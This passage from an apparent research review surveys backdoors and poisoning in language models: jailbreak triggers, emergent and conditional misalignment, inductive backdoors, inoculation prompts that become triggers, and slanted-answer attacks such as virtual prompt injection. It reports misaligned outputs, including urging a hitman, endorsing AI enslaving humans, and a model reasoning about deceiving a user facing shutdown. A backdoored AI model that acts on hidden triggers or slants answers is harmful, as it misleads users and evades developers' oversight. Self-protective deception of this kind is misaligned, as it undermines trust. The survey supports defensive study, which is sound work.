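Without the trigger (last column), the backdoored Mistral answered only 58% of harmful requests, compared with 84% for the original model. The poisoned dataset also paired harmful requests that lacked the trigger with refusals, which seems to have made the model more cautious. A buyer who tested it without the trigger could reasonably conclude that it was safer than the original. The 31-point rise from 58% to 89% measures how much the trigger controls the model, but measuring the added harm requires comparing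 the 89% with the original model's 83%.

Li and colleagues used a different method to test toxic and biased text. It changes the model's internal activations while the model runs, so these results don't belong in the same ranking. On open-ended prompts, the attack raised the rate of toxic answers from 17% to 83% for Llama 2 7B and from 58% to 77% for Llama 3 8B. When Llama 3 8B had to choose between two answers, its toxicity rate fell from 96% to 81%. This payload can harm readers and the groups the text insults.

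For bias on open-ended prompts, three Llama models scored between 95% and 100% before the attack, so their near-100% scores afterwards are almost no evidence of the attack's effect. Such high initial scores also raise the question of how much ordinary text the test counts as biased. Only Vicuna 7B had much room to get worse, and its score rose from 65% to almost 100%.

### Whether a jailbreak backdoor adds anything

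An attacker may not need a backdoor to obtain harmful answers, because people regularly find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. With an open-weight model, the attacker may not need such a prompt either, because they can fine-tune the model themselves. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, at most 2% of which were harmful answers. This taught models to comply with harmful requests without any trigger. Larger models generally learned faster, although the Gemma 2 series probably showed the opposite trend. Someone who only wants harmful answers for themselves can fine-tune their own copy in this way and has no reason to hide the behaviour behind a trigger.

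Rando and Tramèr reply that a backdoor saves the attacker from having to search for a jailbreak. An ordinary jailbreak may take many attempts to find and may fail on the next request, while a planted trigger works on almost any request and is easy to share. A contest they helped to organise gives this some support. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how 12 teams searched for short strings that would make five backdoored Llama 2 models as harmful as possible. A reward model gave lower scores to more harmful answers. Summed over the five models, the average score was 12.0 with no string, −33.4 with the best team's strings and −37.7 with the planted triggers. Only two of the teams' strings beat the planted trigger, both on the same model.

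That comparison favours the backdoor, however. The organisers poisoned 25% of the training data to make the triggers strong, and the rules allowed only strings of 5 to 15 tokens that contained no instructions. Many ordinary jailbreaks are long and consist mostly of instructions. The contest therefore shows only that a planted trigger is hard to beat with another short string, not that it beats jailbreaks in general.

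The better reply to the objection that a backdoor adds little is probably that its trigger can stay secret. A developer can train a model to resist jailbreaks that circulate in public, but not a trigger that nobody has reported. The advantage also grows as safeguards improve. A trigger that works on 90% of requests adds little if ordinary jailbreaks work on 80%, but a great deal if they work on 5%. So the objection seems right for weakly guarded and open-weight models, and much less convincing for a well-guarded model that people can reach only through its developer's service. But to plant a backdoor in such a model, an attacker has to get poisoned data into the developer's own training.

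An attacker who uses a backdoor to deny service wants to ruin someone else's answer, not get one. The closest alternative to a backdoor is prompt injection, which a filter for suspicious instructions might catch.

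## Broad misalignment that appears only with a trigger

Some backdoors cause behavior far beyond anything in the model's training data. For example, a model trained to write insecure code when it sees a trigger may also praise dictators and give dangerous medical advice when the trigger is present.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and others found the underlying effect by accident. They wanted to find out whether a model can describe behaviour it has learned, so they trained models to write insecure code. Betley recalls in *On Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 commentary, that the models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the team checked whether this was true.

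*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a main experiment and its follow-ups. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected.

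The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded each answer for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. In some answers, the fine-tuned model claimed that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

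Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Before publishing, the team that found it asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and most did not expect this one.

Three control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers concluded that the misalignment depends on the intention the examples imply, since an assistant that hides a security hole from a beginner is acting maliciously and one that supplies it on request is not. In the third control, a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model did volunteer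 such answers, but still refused most openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore a different payload from the jailbreak backdoors described earlier.

Other kinds of bad data have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues cite misalignment rates of up to 40% in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

The effect is less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, using 240 prompts instead of the original eight. They compared each insecure-code model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open-weight models, two became misaligned in both training runs and three in only one of the two. The two that did so in both runs each had more than 200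 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original team had picked its eight questions because they gave interesting results. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

### Adding a trigger

To turn this effect into a backdoor, Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. Evans (2025), the project's supervisor, explains in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the broad misalignment also appeared only with the trigger. About 99.9% of the model's answers were aligned when the trigger was absent. When it was present, the model gave misaligned answers more often than the 20% rate of the model trained on insecure code without a trigger. A likely reason is that the trigger recreates the context of the bad examples. In other experiments, asking for answers in the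 form of code also raised the rate of misaligned answers, in one case from 20% to 65%.

This backdoor doesn't fit the formal definition very well, because its payload goes beyond the poisoned examples. The outputs in those examples are all code, but the triggered model also gives harmful answers about marriage, medicine and politics. The attack success rate is therefore the share of triggered answers that a judge considers misaligned. The attacker has little control over what those answers contain.

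A developer who found the poisoned examples might reasonably assume that the backdoor affected only code, and test only that. The examples would also be a minority in an otherwise ordinary dataset, since training the backdoor also requires examples of secure code without the trigger. Evans notes that this could make the misalignment harder to detect.

In later work on models that reason before answering, however, attempts to make emergent misalignment appear only with a trigger often failed.

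### Triggers and payloads that the model infers

In December 2025 Betley and others planted backdoors whose harmful behaviour appeared nowhere in the training data. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, a post on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, describes two of the experiments.

One experiment used the *Terminator* films. In the first film, the Terminator is a machine sent to kill someone, and in the second, a similar machine protects people. The researchers trained a model only on benevolent goals that matched the good Terminator. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the bad Terminator's goals instead.

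The model presumably knew the plots from pretraining. Fine-tuning taught it to behave like a particular character, and the year determined which version of that character it played. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising. The fine-tuning data contains no harmful examples for a filter to remove, and no suspicious string that repeatedly appears alongside bad behaviour.

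The other experiment used 90 questions and answers about personal details, such as taste in music. The answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, but each was harmless by itself and did not identify him. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 90 questions contained the same unusual formatting instruction and that the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples, so they made up about 3% of the data. The resulting model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt contained the formatting instruction, the model could adopt the Hitler persona and become broadly misaligned.

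When Dubiński and colleagues retested this backdoor in GPT-4.1, the triggered model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and only 11% of its answers to the standard eight questions were misaligned. The trigger, a formatting instruction, was in the training data, so the model had to infer only the payload, unlike the *Terminator* model, which also had to infer the trigger.

Inductive backdoors would be hard for an attacker to design because they depend on the model's knowledge of some story or person and on how it generalises, which the attacker can only find out by training a model and testing it. But they show that inspecting examples one at a time can't establish that a dataset is safe.

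### Conditional misalignment without an attacker

A model can also acquire a hidden conditional behaviour unintentionally. Dubiński and colleagues discovered this while testing remedies for emergent misalignment. One popular remedy is to mix the bad examples with a larger number of good ones. Betley and colleagues report that researchers at OpenAI had found emergent misalignment only when insecure code made up at least 75% of such a mixture.

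Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model the standard eight questions with and without an added instruction to format the answer as code. The instruction did not ask for anything harmful, and before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when it was added.

| Model | Share of insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, code-like prompts |
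|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Code-like prompts gave a very different result from the standard test, which would lead a developer to conclude that mixing had worked even with 90% insecure code. On the code-like prompts, the share of insecure code made little difference to GPT-4o, whose rate of misaligned answers rose by less than three percentage points between 20% and 90%. Some answers were misaligned even with 5% insecure code.

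The researchers call this conditional misalignment, meaning misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the context of the bad training examples. In response to such prompts, the model gives harmful advice and endorses extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

Code and conversation are so different that a model might easily keep them apart, so the researchers also tried a mixture in which all the examples looked alike. They created a dataset of recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The researchers then changed the questions to mention the sea or fishing. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was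 bored on a fishing trip. The model had therefore generalised from recipes to business advice, although these rates are much lower than those for code and the researchers had selected the questions.

Further training on good examples worked much better than mixing. The researchers took a GPT-4o model trained entirely on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Its misalignment rate fell to nearly zero on ordinary prompts and to 0.41%, or about one answer in 250, on code-like ones. The rate on code-like prompts was still about ten times the rate on ordinary ones, and came mainly from two of the eight questions. Because both rates were so low, this experiment is better evidence that later training nearly removes conditional misalignment than that it fails. The Sleeper Agents study, which tested deliberately planted triggers, found more persistent behaviour.

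The researchers were playing the role of a developer trying to remove the behaviour, so they did not intend to create a backdoor. A tester still faces much the same problem as with an intended one, because a tester who doesn't know what the bad examples looked like is unlikely to guess the cue. An attacker could also exploit the effect by adding bad examples from one domain and letting the rest of the developer's data hide the result.

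Nearly every prompt to a coding assistant contains code, so a code-like trigger would set off the misalignment almost every time. That would increase the potential harm, but users would also notice it much sooner.

### Remedies that become triggers

Inoculation prompting, another remedy, can itself create a trigger. The developer adds an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the training examples that show it. The aim is for the model to associate the behaviour with the instruction, and so to behave well when the instruction is absent.

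Dubiński and colleagues applied inoculation prompting to the Hitler data, using an instruction about adopting unexpected characters. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent. When they restored the instruction, the model called itself Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for the model without inoculation. Similar instructions sometimes triggered the persona too, as did some with the opposite meaning, such as one telling the model never to adopt such a character. The results varied a lot between training runs, and the persona was much harder to trigger by accident after training with a differently worded inoculation prompt.

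They also revisited one of the original controls, a model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained this way still passed the ordinary test, but when the questions came with a similar educational explanation, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The original conclusion that the stated purpose prevents misalignment therefore holds better for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1.

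These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic began using the method to train its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Anthropic's models learned from answers they had generated themselves, and reasoned before answering. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's, the rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including reasoning in the training data also helped. Anthropic also measured misalignment without the inoculation prompt, so it would not have detected whether the prompt had become a trigger.

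Publicly released models have milder forms of the same problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched several commercial models for behaviours that appear in the wrong context, such as refusing a harmless request. Dubiński and colleagues explain that these faults arise because post-training data comes in separate batches, and models learn accidental links between a batch's formatting and its content. In the search for misplaced refusals, all 75 prompts found for GPT-5.1 produced the fault, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These prompts came from a deliberate search, so the figures don't show how often users encounter the problem. The faults are far less serious than emergent misalignment, but they suggest that ordinary post-training produces accidental triggers.

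### Clean data that strengthens a poisoned effect

Replacing most of the poisoned examples in a dataset with clean ones can make a model more misaligned when the trigger is present. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report cases of this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on answers that exploited flaws in how a task was graded, all under a prompt that asked for such exploits. With only these poisoned examples, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When the poisoned examples made up only 20% of a dataset of the same size and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt it was 4.5%, about the same as before fine-tuning.

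In this experiment, about 190 bad examples had more effect than 970. The figure for each run is its highest rate during training, which exaggerates the results somewhat, though in both conditions.

The effect was much larger for a harmless payload. The researchers instructed a copy of the model to answer in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user with a particular first name. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists to the training data from the model without the German instruction, for users with other names or none, the trained copy answered in German 72.0% of questions that contained the name and 0% of those that did not. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the longer training does not explain the result.

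The proposed explanation is that the poisoned data is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so either one could predict the trait. The model learns to associate the trait with the task, because the task is a much larger part of the input. The trait then doesn't appear in a later conversation that contains the name but not the task. When the training data also includes clean examples of the same task, the task no longer predicts the trait, so the model learns to associate the trait with the name.

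They express this as a simple regression model. Let n be the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure, in numbers of examples, how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The share of the trait that appears in triggered conversations is

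L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 by hand for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples (q = 1) raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72.0%, but because the constants were hand-picked, only the general pattern supports the model. The model also doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes worked without any clean data.

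The formula's prediction about unrelated data mostly held. General instruction data produced no German answers. In the misalignment experiment, poison alone gave a rate of 6.7%. Replacing the matched clean examples with maths problems gave 6.0%, but replacing them with one set of general instructions gave 9.7%.

This complicates the question of whether an attacker needs a certain percentage of the data or a certain number of examples. Clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and it diluted the poison in Rando and Tramèr's. The poison in those studies could work by itself, whereas Clarke and colleagues chose poison that was weak or ineffective until they added a contrast. They tested mainly two small language models, fine-tuned with a method that changes relatively few parameters. It is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in large models.

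A developer could test a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone, find nothing wrong, and then combine the batch with the kind of data that makes it harmful. Screening the text can also miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026), data that had passed a safety screen still made a model misaligned.

Training on clean responses can also weaken a trigger if the prompts contain it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) replaced up to half of the responses under an inoculation prompt with clean ones, and the unwanted behaviour under that prompt decreased in every setup. This would be harder against a deliberate backdoor because the developer would need to know the trigger.

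### Why narrow training has broad effects

The leading explanation is that the model learns a persona, a consistent character that it then plays in many situations. Evans reasons that a helpful assistant would be very unlikely to hide a security hole in a beginner's code, while a malicious one might well do so. Each training step can therefore make the examples more probable by making the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could fit the examples by becoming malicious only when writing code, but if all the examples are bad, nothing in the training discourages a general change.

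This also explains why the misalignment appears only with the trigger. When the dataset includes examples of good behaviour without the trigger, a generally malicious assistant would predict them badly, so training favours a model that is malicious only when the trigger is present. *RL creates split personas* describes backdoors and conditional misalignment as separate characters within one model.

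The most direct evidence comes from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. OpenAI decomposed GPT-4o's activations into features and found that some "misaligned persona" features became more active in emergently misaligned models. Strengthening one of these features made a model more misaligned and weakening it made the model less so, which indicates that the feature affects misalignment and is not merely correlated with it. Some misaligned reasoning models also described themselves as having a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

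In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why a learned behaviour sometimes spreads and sometimes stays tied to its context. They suggest that a model has a default persona, which influences it everywhere, and local personas that depend on the prompt. If the training prompts bring out a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default and the behaviour spreads. If they bring out a more distant persona, the behaviour stays local, as it would in a backdoor.

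Zhao and colleagues tested this with 120 fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each training prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Behaviour learned with prompts that moved the activations further stayed more closely tied to those prompts. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhao and colleagues then ran some of the fine-tuned models while restoring the original model's activations at selected positions in the text. Behaviours that had stayed local depended more on the positions of the training prompt, while those that had spread depended more on the few tokens that introduce every answer. This suggests that the two kinds of behaviour are at least partly separate inside the model, which would explain how good data can remove the general misalignment and leave the conditional part. Dubiński and colleagues cite work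 by Soligo and others that reached a similar conclusion about narrow and broad misalignment. But Zhao and colleagues studied behaviours such as flattery, overly short reasoning and frequent mentions of goblins, so it is still uncertain how well their account applies to a malicious persona.

Other findings fit the persona explanation less well. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, as one would expect of a consistent character. Others behaved harmfully but described themselves as aligned AI systems. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning only removes a filter. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world,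 the replicated model answered that it would make kindness mandatory, which is odd but not evil.

Fine-tuning may also reverse what post-training taught the model about being good. Betley and colleagues tested this on a pretrained model that had no post-training. Fine-tuning it on insecure code still made it misaligned, apparently more so than the post-trained version, so reversal can't be the whole explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, but they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

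Schreiber and Goldstein also disagree with Betley and colleagues about how closely misalignment is tied to learning the task. In a 32-billion-parameter model, Betley and colleagues saw misalignment appear while the model was still getting better at writing insecure code, and doubted that stopping training early would help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the task performance. Stopping early may work less well against hidden misalignment, both because an attacker who controls the training has no reason to do it and because, under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of one of the two consistently affected models behaved much like the fully trained version.

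### Whether bad answers predict harmful conduct

An answer about enslaving humanity harms nobody directly. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. *On Emergent Misalignment* calls the answers cartoonish, because the model seems to say whatever sounds most evil and doesn't try to fool anyone. An assistant that praised Nazis to its users would soon be taken out of service.

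Some other answers are more worrying. When a bored user asked for suggestions, the insecure-code model proposed trying expired medicines from the bathroom cabinet. Following that advice could injure a user who had no bad intentions. If ordinary users often set off the trigger, even a low rate of such answers could do real damage, although most would probably be too strange for anyone to act on.

The misalignment also extends beyond opinions. Betley and colleagues found that insecure-code models did worse on a benchmark of truthfulness and behaved less ethically in text-based games. Schreiber and Goldstein's replication with GPT-4o found the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. Evans describes a reasoning model that, when falsely told it would be shut down, supplied a command that might not have worked and wrote in its reasoning that it intended to deceive the user.

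Dubiński and colleagues summarise Anthropic's research on reinforcement learning, in which models learned to cheat on tasks and became broadly misaligned. Safety training on conversations then removed the misalignment from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. A model's answers in a chat can therefore make it look safer than it is.

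Broad misalignment would be a poor payload for an attacker with a specific aim, because it appears in only some of the triggered answers, its content is hard to predict, and it can be blatant enough to reveal the backdoor. Someone who wants to steal data or promote a candidate would do better to train that behaviour directly. Broad misalignment would suit an attacker who wants to discredit a company's model, or who doesn't care which users get hurt. In the insecure-code and persona experiments, the triggered models only answered questions and took tests, so the damage such a model could do as an agent with real permissions remains unmeasured.

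## Slanted answers and propaganda

Broad misalignment is easy to notice and hard to direct at a specific target. An attacker who wants people to think better of a politician, or worse of a company, needs answers that seem normal but are slightly biased. The politician's or company's name can serve as the trigger.

### Model spinning

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built backdoors of this kind in 2021, mainly in models that summarise news. An attacker could try to do this by poisoning the training data with slanted summaries, but somebody would have to write thousands of them, and a new politician or product may not yet have any articles to summarise. The researchers avoided this problem by having a second model, a sentiment classifier, score the summaries during training. They inserted the chosen name into existing articles and trained the summariser towards four goals:

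- match the human-written summary when the article does not contain the name
- avoid the slant in those summaries
- produce the slant when the article contains the name
- still match the human-written summary when it does

The last goal keeps the slanted summaries plausible. When the researchers dropped the second and fourth goals, nearly all summaries of triggered articles were positive, but they shared almost no words with the human-written ones.

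The main experiment used about 200,000 BBC news articles. The unmodified model's summaries were positive 41.2% of the time. The spun model's were positive 65.3% of the time when the article contained the name and 40.3% when it did not. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 on articles that contained the name.

One test article was about Livingston, a Scottish town with a mining past. A model trained to be positive wrote a summary about optimism for the town's future, while a model trained to be negative wrote that people were disappointed with the mining industry. Both summaries got higher ROUGE-1 scores (37.3 and 35.7) than the unmodified model's neutral summary (32.1), so a developer who relied on this measure would have preferred either slanted summary to the neutral one.

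The 65.3% figure probably overstates how positive the summaries would seem to a reader. The same classifier guided the training and graded the summaries, so the model may partly have learned to raise that classifier's scores. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left tests with human readers to later work.

Spinning also worked less well on some tasks than on others. A model that continued news stories produced positive text 94.4% of the time, up from 48.3%, but one of its stories used the word "fantastic" so often that any reader would notice. In translation from German to English, the share of outputs with the chosen sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but accuracy fell much more. The translation score, which also measures overlap with human-written text, dropped from 39.4 to 32.1. The researchers attribute this drop to the shorter texts, in which changing one word can alter the meaning.

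Many summaries stayed negative even when the article contained the name. The slant depended on where in the article the name appeared, which the attacker can't control. Some articles, such as a report of a fatal accident, also can't be summarized both coherently and positively. The increase in positive summaries varied by name, from 8 to 30 percentage points across 15 names and phrases, with no obvious link to how common the name was.

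The slant weakened considerably when it had to pass through somebody else's training. The researchers tried three routes:

| What the attacker supplies | Positive summaries with the name present | Increase over the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted summaries in the victim's training data | 53.7% | 12.5 points |
| A pretrained model that the victim turns into a summariser | 47.6% | 6.4 points |
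| A finished summariser that the victim trains further | 44.8% | 3.6 points |

An increase of 3.6 points means about one extra positive summary in 28. Poisoning the training data worked better, but the attacker's summaries made up 28% of the combined training set, far more than most attackers could expect to contribute. These experiments used a summariser with 140 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

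### Virtual prompt injection

Two years later, Yan and colleagues found a simpler way to slant a chatbot. People often add instructions to their questions, such as to keep the answer short. Virtual prompt injection makes a model behave as if such an instruction, the virtual prompt, were present whenever a certain topic comes up. In the sentiment experiments, the virtual prompt asked for a subtly more negative or more positive tone towards the topic. The researchers had a stronger model answer questions that included the instruction, then removed it and used the questions and answers as training data. An attacker can therefore describe the slant in ordinary language and, unlike in model spinning, doesn't need to design a special training method.

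The researchers tested the attack on Alpaca, an early open-weight chatbot with 7 billion parameters, by poisoning 1% of its fine-tuning data. They then used ChatGPT to judge the sentiment of answers to 200 new questions on each topic. The table also shows results for the unmodified model when they openly added the instruction to each question.

| Topic and intended slant | Unmodified | Unmodified, with an open instruction | Backdoored |
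|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 93% | 97% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73% |

In every case, the backdoor slanted Alpaca's answers more than the open instruction did. Alpaca was not very good at following instructions, but the poisoned data gave it examples from a model that was. When the researchers openly instructed that stronger model to be negative, its figures were 44%, 76.5% and 34%, which the backdoored Alpaca almost matched.

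With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative; with half as many, 26% were. Poisoning more than 1% of the data made no further difference. A negative answer would have been a bad response to some of the questions, which asked for a simple fact or a list of Biden's achievements.

Abortion was the hardest topic to slant negatively. Yan and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained much more debate about abortion than about OpenAI, which was then fairly new, so the model's answers about the company were easier to slant. If they are right, the easiest targets would be new candidates and new products, which are also the ones readers know least about.

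The slant reduced the quality of the answers. GPT-4's average rating fell from 7.3 out of 10 to 5.3 for answers about Biden, and from 7.0 to 4.4 for answers about OpenAI. Its ratings on unrelated requests hardly changed. The researchers read some of the answers and thought the bias was hard to spot without checking other sources, but they didn't test this on ordinary readers. The loss of quality also helps developers who inspect the training data. Removing examples that ChatGPT rated poorly stopped most of the attacks, although it was less effective against the positive slant on Biden and both slants on abortion.

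Users can't easily correct the slant by asking for a fair answer. Asking for an accurate and unbiased answer had almost no effect on Alpaca. It worked better on a poisoned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the share of negative answers about Biden fell from 29% to 12%, but that was still far above the unpoisoned model's 0.5%.

### When the developer is the attacker

Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoored Llama 2 chat models to measure how strong a slant a company could build into its own model. They used the same three topics as Yan and colleagues and poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning data. They compared two attacks triggered by specific words with three triggered by the topic itself.

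A small OpenAI model scored how negative each answer was, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The unmodified model averaged 0.13. Attacks triggered by specific words raised the average to about 0.2, while virtual prompt injection raised it to 0.37 or 0.48, depending on the format of the poisoned answers. Virtual prompt injection did not lower the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

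A higher poisoning rate helped some attacks much more than others. Virtual prompt injection was about as strong at 5% as at 100%. Plain fine-tuning on the model's own slanted answers had almost no effect on portrayals of OpenAI at 5% (0.15) but reached 0.58 at 100%. The highest score in the study, 0.61 for Biden, came from a model that few people would want to use, because its MMLU accuracy had fallen from 46% to 21%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing.

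A positive slant was much harder to produce. The best attacks lowered the negativity score only from 0.13 to 0.10, and some attacks raised it. Das and colleagues agree with Yan and colleagues that the original models were already so positive that there was little room to make them more positive. They also measured perplexity, which is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability. The positive training answers had higher perplexity than the negative ones on all three topics, for example 7.5 against 6.0 for OpenAI, so the model would need to change more to learn them.

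These two explanations conflict slightly, because a model that assigns a higher probability to negative answers should not be so positive by default. Perhaps the exaggerated praise an attacker wants differs from the mild approval the model normally gives.

The scale may be part of the reason. Its lowest score means only that an answer contains no negativity, so a neutral answer and a gushing one could both get a 0. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly and found that their share rose from 35.5% to 73% for questions about abortion. An attacker can therefore make a model more positive about a divisive subject, though this seems hardest for subjects the model already praises.

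Das and colleagues also tried two ways of removing the slant. Retraining the model to process text more consistently from layer to layer reduced its MMLU score substantially, yet the strongest negative backdoors kept much of their effect. Comparing the model's output with a clean model's, and replacing suspicious words as they appeared, worked better and did little damage. But this requires a clean model that the user trusts, and running both models means holding them in memory and doubling the computation. Some attempts to remove a positive slant made the model more negative than it had been before the attack.

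All of these results come from one old family of models, with another model as the judge. Das and colleagues expect similar results from other designs but did not test any.

### Deliberate propaganda and slanted answers received unawares

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe two ways to use a spun model. The attacker can run it to write propaganda, such as slanted news summaries for social media, or get other people to adopt it, so that their users unknowingly receive slanted answers. The first use requires the attacker to find an audience. The second reaches the adopters' existing users, but it relies on the backdoor to keep the slant hidden.

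A propagandist can tell an ordinary chatbot what to argue. American political campaigns already do something similar openly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes firms that give a chatbot a candidate's material, instruct it in how to talk to voters and let it text with them, sometimes to change their minds. A backdoor would add little here, since the campaign controls the model and its instructions.

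The difficulty for a campaign is getting people to listen. One firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million text messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 messages. Covert operations have the same problem. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026), three groups of China-linked accounts active before the November 2026 vote got most of their attention from within their own circles. In the same election, advertisers spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated political ads, many of which were too absurd to believe.

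A compromised assistant already has users who come to it with questions and have no reason to treat its answers as propaganda. The slant may also spread beyond the conversation, for example when an employee pastes a summary into a report whose readers don't know that a model wrote the summary. The company that runs the assistant is harmed too, since people would blame it for the slant.

The attacker gives up control in exchange. They can't choose which users ask about the topic, and they can't follow up with a user who doubts the answer. The transfer results for model spinning also suggest that further training by someone else may weaken the slant.

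A developer that wants to slant its own product could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, but Yan and colleagues point out that users might extract the instruction or an auditor might find it in the logs. If the slant is trained into the model's weights instead, there is no instruction to find.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A campaign's chatbot can do either. A hidden slant is closer to manipulation even when every sentence is true, because readers don't know somebody chose the facts to influence them.

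### How far such answers could move opinion

The backdoor experiments measured how slanted the text was, not how it affected readers. The persuasion studies below measured how chatbots change people's opinions, but none tested a backdoored model. Researchers instead set up the chatbots to argue or to lean one way, so the results show what slanted answers might do to people if a backdoor produced them reliably.

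The closest comparison is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

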